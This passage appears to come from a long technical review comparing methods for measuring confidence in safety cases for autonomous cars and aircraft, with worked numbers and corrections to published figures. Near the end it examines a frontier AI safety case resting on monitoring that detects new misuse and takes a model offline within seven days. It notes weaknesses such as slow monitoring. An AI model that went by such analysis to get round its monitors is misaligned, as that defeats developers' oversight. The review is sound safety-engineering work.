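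A simpler alternative is to forget old data at a fixed rate. This helps an engineer notice a lasting decline early, but a single violation has little effect. With a memory of about 100 frames, one violation lowers belief by only about 0.01.

A system can also keep ordinary Bayesian updating, with its fixed success rate, and use a cautious threshold for decisions. Suppose the claim is that at least 99.5% of frames are good, and the detector's first 1,000 frames were all good. Starting from a flat prior, the probability that the claim is false is 0.7%. One bad frame raises it to 4.0%, and a second raises it to 12%.

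Suppose driving on when the claim is false is 50 times as bad as restricting the car when the claim is true. The operator should then restrict the car whenever the probability that the claim is false exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. The first bad frame raises the probability above this limit, and it then takes about 170 clean frames, or 17 seconds, to bring it back below.

The mean success rate falls only from 0.999 to 0.998 in the meantime. Ordinary updating looks slow partly because people watch the mean, but the decision depends on the probability that the rate is unacceptably low.

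With this approach, though, one bad frame after 10,000 clean ones would not bring the probability anywhere near 2%. That is correct if the success rate is fixed, but an operator who wants a response to every violation, regardless of the record, still needs an alarm that the monitor triggers directly.

Two of these three methods react to a single violation at least as strongly as the challenger does, and the third can trigger an immediate restriction. The need for speed therefore does not by itself justify abandoning Bayes' rule, although each method needs its own assumptions and none has every desired property. The remaining arguments for the runtime rule are that it is simple to compute and needs no likelihoods.

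### Could a bookmaker exploit the rule?

Philosophers have a more general argument against updating by any rule other than Bayes' rule. The axioms of probability only relate the probabilities a person holds at one time. They do not require a person who learns E to adopt the probability they previously gave to a claim on the assumption of E. That requirement, called conditionalization, needs a separate argument.

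The best-known argument that degrees of belief should satisfy the probability axioms involves a "Dutch book", a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey. In the basic version, a person who believes a claim to degree q regards $q as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If the person's degrees of belief violate the axioms, a bookmaker can combine bets that the person considers fair individually but that together lose the person money whatever happens.

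David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief over time. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) reports that Paul Teller publicized Lewis's proof in 1973 and that Lewis published his own version only in 1999. The proof applies to anyone who plans to follow an update rule other than Bayesian updating, provided the bookmaker knows the plan.

The runtime rule is such a plan, so we can construct the bets. Suppose the detector has 18 successes and a base rate of 0.5, and an engineer treats projected probabilities as fair prices. The engineer assigns probability 0.234 to exactly one violation in the next ten-frame window. If that happens, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 28/30 = 0.933 that the frame after the window will be good, while the runtime rule gives 0.858.

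1. Before the window, the engineer pays $93.33 for a ticket that pays $100 if the frame after the window is good. The bookmaker refunds the price unless the window contains exactly one violation.
2. The engineer also pays $1.75 for a ticket that pays $7.50 if the window contains exactly one violation. This is fair, because 0.234 × $7.50 = $1.75.
3. If the window does contain exactly one violation, the engineer now values the first ticket at $85.83, and sells it back at that price.

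If there is exactly one violation, the engineer loses $7.50 on the first ticket and makes $5.75 on the second, for a net loss of $1.75. Otherwise, the bookmaker refunds the first ticket and the second is worthless, so the engineer still loses the $1.75 it cost.

### An alarm level instead of a betting rate

An obvious objection to the betting argument is that safety engineers don't bet on camera frames. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can always avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and that the same person would be guaranteed a profit if a bookmaker took the other side of every bet. It also describes cases in which a reasonable degree of belief differs from the odds a person should offer.

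The version with bets at different times is especially controversial. One reason, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, is that such arguments seem to prove too much. Gallow argues that the ones for conditionalization are invalid. David Christensen compares a person whose beliefs change to two people who disagree. A bookmaker can also profit from two people with different opinions, but we don't conclude that either is irrational. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, replies with an analogy from computing. He argues that all these inconsistencies require an uncorrected fault that passes on arbitrary values, so there is no principled reason to excuse only some of them.

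Christensen's comparison is not very convincing for the runtime rule. Two people may disagree because they have different evidence or judgment, but here one algorithm produces both numbers, and the engineer knows what the algorithm will do before the window starts.

A better reply on behalf of Herd and Heinemann is that the opinion is meant as an alarm level, not a betting rate. A smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast doesn't mean the house is probably on fire. Its designers accepted false alarms because a missed fire is much worse. Similarly, a belief of 0.876 after one violation could be a signal to pay attention, which wouldn't commit anyone to betting at those odds.

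I think this reply answers the bookmaker's argument, but it conflicts with Herd and Heinemann's aim of passing runtime evidence through the same calculus as the rest of the safety case. The operators for combining claims treat an opinion as describing how probable a claim is. If the opinion about the cone detector is an alarm level, multiplying it by an opinion based on test results has no clear meaning. After 10,000 frames with 100 violations, a belief of 0.11 would make the top claim look almost certainly false, even though only 1% of frames were bad. The Beta distribution they draw for the updated claim would have no clear meaning either.

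Another argument for conditionalization does not depend on bets. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) lists it as the argument from expected pragmatic utility. Roughly, it holds that anyone who must make a decision after seeing some evidence, including a fleet operator, does best by their present estimates if they plan to decide using conditionalized probabilities.

Suppose the operator restricts a car when belief falls below 0.86. Two cars have identical detectors, and each has a record of 37 good frames and one bad one, but belief is 0.869 for the first car and 0.848 for the second, so the operator restricts only the second. If the detectors' success rate is fixed, the two cars are equally risky, so the operator is either restricting the second car needlessly or failing to restrict the first when it should be restricted. If the rate can change, treating the cars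 differently may be sensible, but a model of how the rate changes should then determine how much the treatment differs.

An alarm also has to be judged by how many real problems it catches, how early it catches them, and how often it goes off when nothing is wrong. Herd and Heinemann don't report any of these figures. It would be simpler to keep a Bayesian opinion for the safety case and a separate alarm for the operator.

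### Denney and Pai's aircraft

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) contains an earlier example of such a separation. In it, an aircraft taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The danger is that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. Several barriers protect against this, including one that disengages the network when the runway markings are hard to see.

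In 32 flight tests, this barrier worked 24 times and failed 8 times. Denney and Pai represent its reliability as Beta(24, 8), with a mean of 0.75. Their safety performance indicator allows at most two failures in ten taxi operations.

In the example, the operator then lets the network stay engaged for longer before the barrier acts, to get more aircraft through. The barrier now fails in four of ten operations. This violates the indicator, so someone has to investigate. Separately, Bayes' rule updates the reliability to Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 0.714. In a risk model that links the barriers to possible accidents, the probability of running off the runway then rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a ratio of 1.49.

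The official risk category stays the same, so a manager who looked only at the category would see no problem. If the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, which exceeds the safety target even though nobody has seen an accident. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margins "practical drift". They suggest tracking the ratio over time, since a rising trend would reveal the drift.

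This is more useful to an engineer than the runtime rule, because it gives the change in the risk of a particular accident. With W = 2, the runtime rule would treat the ten operations as a window with four violations, move a third of the belief to disbelief, and give the barrier a projected probability of 0.48.

I don't think Denney and Pai's pooled figure of 0.714 is right either. The operator changed the barrier after the 32 old tests, so they don't measure the reliability of the current one. The ten new operations alone give 0.6, which makes the pooled figure too optimistic. A new run should start at the change, which nobody has to detect because the operator made it.

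The counts have a second problem. Denney and Pai treat the six operations without a failure as successes of the barrier, but when they update the probability of obscured markings, they assume that the markings were obscured only four times. If so, the barrier had to act only four times and failed every time, and the update should give Beta(24, 12), with a mean of 0.667. If it had to act in all ten operations, obscured markings are more common than they calculate. In either case, the risk would rise by more than 49%. This is the same kind of mistake as counting an empty road as a success for the cone detector.

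Denney and Pai also acknowledge that the simple model of independent trials may suit only the first data, and that engineers would have to recheck it as more comes in. They note that their prototype passes only the means through the risk model, so the final risk figure has no measure of uncertainty. Subjective Logic could help because it carries uncertainty through every step.

### CUBICS and the return to Bayes

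Subjective Logic doesn't require a non-Bayesian update, as two of the researchers behind the runtime rule showed a few months later. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) has no challenger. It updates opinions only by adding evidence, and describes this as a Bayesian update.

The main idea is to divide the conditions in which a car drives into situations, such as "rain, strong wind, night", and to keep a separate opinion for each. When the situation is uncertain, the system divides each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if the probability of clear weather is 0.8 and that of fog is 0.2, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for clear weather and 0.2 to the record for fog.

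The first test of this was a simulation with eight situations, each with a known failure rate. The system started with almost no information and ran for 5,000 cycles. By the end, the estimates had converged towards the true rates, and the distributions were wider for situations that rarely occurred.

The runtime rule would fail this test. With one violation per 100 frames and ten-frame windows, its belief would be about 0.21 after 5,000 frames, although 99% of the frames were good. Both methods use the same opinions and the same fusion, so the difference comes from the challenger.

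The simulation was easy, however, because the system always knew which situation it was in. When it doesn't know, splitting each observation 0.8 to 0.2 between the situations only approximates Bayes' rule. Suppose clear weather has a probability of 0.8 and fog 0.2, and the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 30% in fog. After a miss, Bayes' rule gives fog a probability of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.008) = 0.88, yet *CUBICS* would assign most of the failure to clear weather. If the weather sensor always reported the same 0.8 and 0.2, the estimated failure rates for both conditions would converge to 6.8%, which is wrong for both.

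Herd, Kelly and Trapp found a milder form of this when they deliberately assigned some clear-weather results to other conditions. The estimates for the different situations moved closer together, and the effect was strongest where there was little data.

They also tested the method on 10,000 real road images from the BDD100K dataset. The detector found 65% of the people in them overall and the same share on clear days, but the overall figure hides worse results in other conditions. The detector found 58% on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog result gives the opinion (0.208, 0.708, 0.083) and a projected probability of 0.25.

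They are too lenient about the fog result, placing it among the situations where performance looks adequate but needs more testing. With a flat prior, detecting 5 of 22 people makes it 99.5% probable that the detector finds fewer than half of the people in such fog. That figure is somewhat too high if several of the 22 people were in the same image, but an engineer should still restrict the car in these conditions before collecting more data.

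Dividing the record by situation also makes ordinary updating more responsive, because each situation has a shorter history. One failure hardly changes the projected probability when the record covers thousands of frames, but lowers it from 0.95 to 0.905 when the record for that situation contains only 18 successes. But the number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 situations, and most would have very little data.

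*CUBICS* does not solve the problem that led Herd and Heinemann to add a challenger. The paper concedes that fusion never discounts old observations, so the estimates may become overconfident when a detector gets worse. In its record for clear days, the detector found 65% of 4,242 people. If a software update halved that rate, the estimate would still be 59% after another 1,000 people.

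## 2023 to 2026: practitioners' doubts and competing methods

Every method described so far needs someone to supply numbers and someone else to act on the result. Because companies seldom publish their safety cases, researchers knew little about whether safety engineers used such methods, so Diemert asked engineers directly.

### Interviews with 19 practitioners

Diemert emailed 29 people from his professional network and interviewed 19 of them, all with experience of real assurance cases. On average they had worked in assurance for 16 years. Nine had experience in the car industry and seven in aviation, and 13 came from North America.

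Two analysts read the transcripts separately and gave each passage one to three labels, such as "more work", from a shared list. Their detailed labels matched 58% of the time before they met to discuss their differences and 97% afterwards. The 58% is the better guide to how clear-cut the answers were, because the meetings gave the analysts a chance to converge. Diemert counted a view only if both analysts had assigned its label.

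Fifteen people knew of numerical methods for assessing confidence, but only two had used one on a real system:

| Experience with numerical methods | Negative opinion | Positive opinion | No clear opinion | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaware of them | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Aware, but never used one | 11 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Used one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 1 | 5 | 19 |

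All 19 had relied on some form of peer review, and 12 had used defeaters. Diemert does not list Subjective Logic among the methods they had used.

He also asked what kept people from assessing confidence at all:

- Thirteen mentioned the extra work. One safety case that Diemert cites has about 500 elements, and some numerical methods need two to four inputs for each, or 1,000 to 2,000 numbers in total.
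- Twelve found the guidance inadequate. One couldn't tell how the algorithm worked, and another didn't know which method suited which task.
- Ten didn't know how to interpret the results. If a score rises from 0.82 to 0.87, is the system now ready for use?
- Nine worried about subjectivity, since two engineers may enter quite different numbers.
- Nine saw no good reason to trust the result.

Some of these complaints apply to written methods too, but people were harsher about numbers. One said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number".

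No new labels appeared after the 18th of the 19 interviews, so the list of complaints is probably close to complete for people like those interviewed. The interviews are much weaker evidence of how common each complaint is. Thirteen of the 19 interviewees were critics, and even if they had been a random sample, the true share of critics could lie anywhere between about 46% and 85%. But the interviewees were people within reach of Diemert's network, and they may share his outlook.

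Eleven of the 13 critics knew of numerical methods but had never used one on a real system, and neither of the two interviewees who had used one was critical. The interviews are therefore good evidence of why engineers avoid these methods, but not of how the methods perform. Interviewees' opinions also can't settle whether a confidence figure is accurate.

### How Diemert rates Subjective Logic

Diemert is a co-author of the paper that introduced the skeptical and refuting challengers, so Subjective Logic would have been an obvious basis for his own method. He compared it with four other theories on five requirements, most of which came out of the interviews:

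| Requirement | Probability | Subjective Logic | Dempster-Shafer | Fuzzy sets | Possibility theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can represent the effect of defeaters | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong |
| Reduces subjectivity | None | Strong | Some | Some | Strong |
| Gives results that outsiders can interpret | None | Some | Some | Strong | Strong |
| Is easy to understand | Strong | None | None | Strong | Some |
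| Can express detailed reasoning | None | None | None | None | None |

Subjective Logic does well on subjectivity because an engineer can admit ignorance instead of inventing a firm belief. It loses marks on interpretation because outsiders tend to mistake any number between 0 and 1 for a frequency. If they hear "88% confident that the system will harm nobody", they may conclude that it harms somebody 12 times in 100. Diemert gives it no credit for understandability because its operators are complicated and unfamiliar to most engineers.

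He based these ratings on his own analysis, not a trial with engineers. The difference on interpretation is also smaller than the ratings suggest. Possibility theory scores well there because an engineer can describe its values in words, but Pope and Jøsang had already linked words such as "likely" to opinions in 2005. The low mark for understandability is harder to dispute, because few readers would trace the misleading 0.98 in Herd, Zacchi and Burton's safety contract to its base rate.

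### Certus: words and readable rules

Diemert's method, Certus, combines possibility theory with fuzzy sets. In possibility theory, a claim's possibility is the degree to which it is consistent with the evidence, and its necessity is the degree to which the evidence supports it. Someone who knows nothing about a claim assigns it a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.

Diemert combines the two into one scale of belief, from −1 (certainly false) through 0 (complete uncertainty) to +1 (certainly true). His printed formula is reversed for negative values. It gives a belief of −0.9 a possibility of 0.9, while his diagram implies 0.1.

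Engineers can choose a word instead of a point on this scale, and a fuzzy set defines which degrees of belief the word covers. In one of Diemert's examples, "high" fully covers 0.6 to 0.9 and partly covers the values on either side. Two experts who would argue over 0.62 and 0.71 may both accept "moderate". But somebody still has to define the words. In the earlier paper *Certus*, by Diemert and Jens Weber, "high" fully covers values only up to 0.8 instead of 0.9.

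The best reason to use Certus is that engineers can write their own readable rules for passing belief up the argument. For example, an argument might conclude that an adaptive cruise control is harmless when switched off. One sub-claim is that it will not request braking or engine power while off, and another is that it has no other way to affect the car. Diemert suggests that if belief in the second sub-claim is high enough, the conclusion should get the same belief as the first, and otherwise it should get the lower of the two beliefs.

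He says that none of the five theories can express this rule directly. Probability can't because the rule lets the conclusion be "certain" when one of its sub-claims is only "high", and no assignment of probabilities allows that if the conclusion needs both sub-claims. Allowing any rule also allows incoherent ones, which the fixed operators of Subjective Logic partly prevent.

A rule can also go wrong in less obvious ways. *Certus* describes a built-in rule, FUSE, which numbers the words from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", counts defeaters as negative, and rounds the average down. Suppose a claim has "high" evidence (4) and one defeater with "low" credibility (−2). The average is 1, or "very low". If the engineers then refute the defeater completely, it counts as 0 and the average rises only to 2, or "low". Raising and refuting a doubt has lowered the claim from "high" to "low", which fits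 none of Diemert's three readings of a resolved doubt. His dissertation has separate rules for each reading.

Another option is to take the minimum. For a long list of hazards, this avoids the very low figures that multiplication produces, but it greatly overstates confidence if the doubts are independent.

Diemert tested how stable and sensitive the calculations are and whether they scale to large arguments, and applied Certus to a case study. These tests address practitioners' complaints about effort and transparency, but not the accuracy of the resulting belief.

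### Assurance 2.0: a sound argument before any probability

In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, the calculation comes last, after a logical check and a search for defeaters.

The logical check is stricter than usual because the conclusion of each step must follow with certainty from its sub-claims and a "side-claim", which states the conditions under which the step works. For example, if engineers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with each hazard on a list, the side-claim is that the list is complete.

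Bloomfield and Rushby show why this matters with an example that NASA's Graydon and Holloway had used against another method. The example assumes 90% confidence that the engineers dealt with the listed hazards. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 85% to 0.01%, the other method lowers confidence in safety only from 89% to 86%. Assurance 2.0 multiplies the 90% by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete, so its result falls from 76.5% to almost nothing. In practice, reviewers would have rejected the argument before anyone calculated these figures.

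Reviewers also have to separate what the evidence measured from what it is supposed to show. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American warplanes in the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These counts left out the planes that had been lost, a problem that more precise arithmetic would not have revealed. Abraham Wald concluded that planes hit in the engines were the ones that failed to return, so the engines needed the armor even though the fuselage had more holes per square foot.

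This is the strongest argument for Assurance 2.0, and it applies to Subjective Logic as much as to ordinary probability. An opinion calculated from 2,440 cones in a simulator has very little uncertainty, whether or not the simulator resembles the road.

### Confidence from failure-free operation

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend conservative Bayesian inference for systems that have run without failing. If software has run for n hours without a critical failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50%. But if engineers were already 95% confident that the software had no critical faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without one.

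The method is conservative because it makes the worst assumption about everything except that prior confidence. Let p be the prior probability that the software has no critical faults. If it does have some, let x be the chance that it would get through n hours anyway. With a constant failure rate, the chance of getting through 11n hours is then x^11. Given n hours without failure, the probability of 10n more is:

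[p + (1−p)·x^11] / [p + (1−p)·x]

The value of x is unknown, so we use the one that makes the result smallest. For p = 0.95, that x is about 0.78, and the probability of 10n more hours without failure is at least 0.96. For p = 0.5, the lower bound on that probability is only about 0.60.

Nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior. An engineer who is 95% sure that a system has no critical faults should assign a probability of at least 0.95 to it operating without failure for any period, even before it has run. After n failure-free hours, this bound rises to 0.96 for the next 10n hours. The 95% has to come from the safety case, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby care so much about the argument.

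One critical failure proves that the software has a fault and reduces p to zero, a much larger reduction than the refuting challenger causes. The cone detector's engineers could not apply the method to individual cones, because the detector is already known to miss some of them. They would have to define a failure that they believe never happens, such as missing an entire row of cones.

### When calculation sharpens judgment

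Bloomfield and Rushby value the calculated figures mainly for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of an argument or deciding how much rigor a less critical system can do without. In one example they model software testing with a Bayesian network. Testers compare the software's output with the answers given by a "test oracle", which may itself be wrong. In Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation, a faulty system has a 33% chance of passing. If the engineers first insist on a specification that is easy to test, a correct oracle becomes more likely and the chance drops to 13%.

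They say that they "plucked from the air" the inputs, and that the relationships matter more than the values. In their own table, a faulty system has at most a 30% chance of passing, however bad the oracle is, so the 33% can't be right. Recalculating from the printed inputs gives 14% before the extra requirement and 8% after it. The advice to look at the oracle still holds, but a manager who saw only the 33% could not have noticed the mistake.

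They also give a formula that connects confidence with risk:

overall risk = P(argument correct) × risk if correct + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose an argument concludes that the risk of a fatal accident is one in a million, and engineers are 95% confident in the argument. Suppose also that the risk is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then about 51 in a million. Almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt, so work to reduce the one-in-a-million figure further would be wasted. Using the confidence figure to find where the risk comes from is better than asking whether 95% is high enough.

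### A safety case for frontier AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to an "inability" argument, which holds that an AI model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, in this case through cyber misuse. According to the study, from early 2025, such an argument may be adequate for the models of the time, but more capable models would probably need stronger arguments.

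Developers can't test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Part of the argument therefore claims that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline. It rests on three sub-claims, with probabilities invented for illustration:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day (0.6).
- The developer updates its safety case within five days of that (0.9).
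- The developer takes the model offline within one more day (0.8).

There are also four side-claims, for example that the steps follow each other without delay. Multiplying all seven probabilities gives a confidence of about 0.2. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. They total more than 1, so confidence is 0. The study says that this second method also assumes independent claims, but its lower bound holds whether or not they are. For either method to give 95% confidence, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%, and these seven are only a fragment of a much larger argument.

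Both methods typically give low figures, but this one is also low because 0.2 is the probability that every step meets its own deadline, whereas the claim is only about the total time. If detection takes two days and the update three, the developer still finishes within seven. If the claim has a 50% chance of being true when some step misses its deadline, the law of total probability gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Subjective Logic can include this estimate, because each link has an opinion for the case in which the premise fails. If an engineer sets that opinion to full disbelief, as Herd and colleagues did in their worked example, the result is 0.2 again.

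Two of the defeaters in the study concern this fragment: monitoring may not be fast enough, and staff may not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. Under Assurance 2.0, either leaves the seven-day claim unsupported, and the 0.2 has no meaning until someone resolves both.

That rule doesn't specify where engineers should start, so the study proposes that they prioritize doubts that are likely to prove justified, easy to investigate, and important to the top claim. The probabilities help engineers judge importance. Raising the probability for monitoring from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.2 to 0.3, while raising the one for the shutdown from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it only to about 0.23.

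If the engineers can't resolve the doubt about monitoring, they may accept it as a residual doubt, but only after assessing the risk. The study points out that this is close to circular. The developer relies on monitoring because it can't foresee the attacks, and for the same reason it can't estimate how much harm an attack would do if it were detected late.

The study also suggests making the starting probabilities less subjective by having language models act as the experts in a Delphi process, in which a panel revises its estimates over several rounds. Anyone could then repeat the exercise, but the estimates could still be wrong, so this answers only part of the practitioners' complaint.

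### True, false or uncertain

Hafver and colleagues' method uses no numbers. An assessor calls a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise calls it uncertain. Knowledge is strong if the evidence points consistently one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy, and the methods behind it are sound. An assessor may also assume a claim is true without strong evidence if somebody can enforce it or would notice in time if it became false.

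The assessor then works upward through the argument using three-valued logic. The new part is a rule that the sub-claims determine a conclusion's value only if the justification for that step is true. If the justification is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain.

This works well in the case of the team that tested the wrong version of its detector. The test report no longer justifies the claim, so the claim becomes uncertain rather than false.

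Their example is a machine-learned tool that finds cracks in photographs. It does about as well as experts looking at the same images, but nobody knows whether experts would find more cracks by inspecting the real structure. The good test result can't make up for this missing comparison, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection is uncertain.

Hafver and colleagues say that any uncertain claim makes the top claim uncertain. This holds unless the argument contains an OR, where one true alternative is enough. Without an OR, an argument with one small gap gets the same verdict as one made up mostly of guesses. They accept this because they think nobody should approve an argument with open uncertainties. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on real cases.

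They mention a numerical version of their rule, in which A is what the sub-claims imply and B is the justification:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

They warn against using the formula because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports. The formula gives the same projected probability as Subjective Logic does after discounting, with a base rate of 0.5. If P(A) is 0.9 and P(B) is 0.7, the result is 0.78. Discounting the opinion (0.9, 0.1, 0) gives (0.63, 0.07, 0.30), which has the same projected probability but also shows that 0.30 of the belief is uncommitted.

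### The same doubt under four methods

Suppose a claim about the cone detector has the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), or "high" belief in Certus, and a reviewer objects that nobody tested the detector on wet roads. The table shows what happens to the claim as the engineers look into the objection. In the middle column, belief in the objection is 0.3, or "low". The first row uses the simple formula for the refuting challenger, and the second uses the FUSE rule from the *Certus* paper.

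| Method | Nobody has examined the objection | It seems slightly credible | The engineers have refuted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuting challenger | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.56, 0.34, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Certus | No result until someone rates the objection | Very low | Low |
| Assurance 2.0 | Unsupported | Unsupported, unless accepted as a residual doubt | Supported |
| Three-valued logic | Uncertain | Uncertain | True |

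Of the four methods, only the refuting challenger treats an unexamined objection the same as a refuted one. Assurance 2.0 and three-valued logic are safer to use before a system is approved, because with them nobody can gain confidence by ignoring a doubt.

A car already on the road needs a more graded response, because if every missed cone were an open defeater, the top claim would be unsupported most of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby would avoid this by putting the probability inside the claim, for example "the detector misses fewer than one cone in 20", so that a single miss does not contradict it. The operator then needs to test that rate statistically, which ordinary Bayesian updating can do.

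In defence of Subjective Logic, Herd and Heinemann argue that it makes uncertainty visible and provides an audit trail. The discounting example supports the first point, since reporting only 0.78 would hide the missing knowledge. But the table shows that uncertainty about an unexamined objection is not carried through to the claim.

Subjective Logic also provides an audit trail, but this does not set it apart from Certus, where engineers can inspect every rule, or Assurance 2.0, which requires a written justification for each step. An auditor can check that 0.8 × 0.7 is 0.56, but not that 0.3 was the right belief in the objection.
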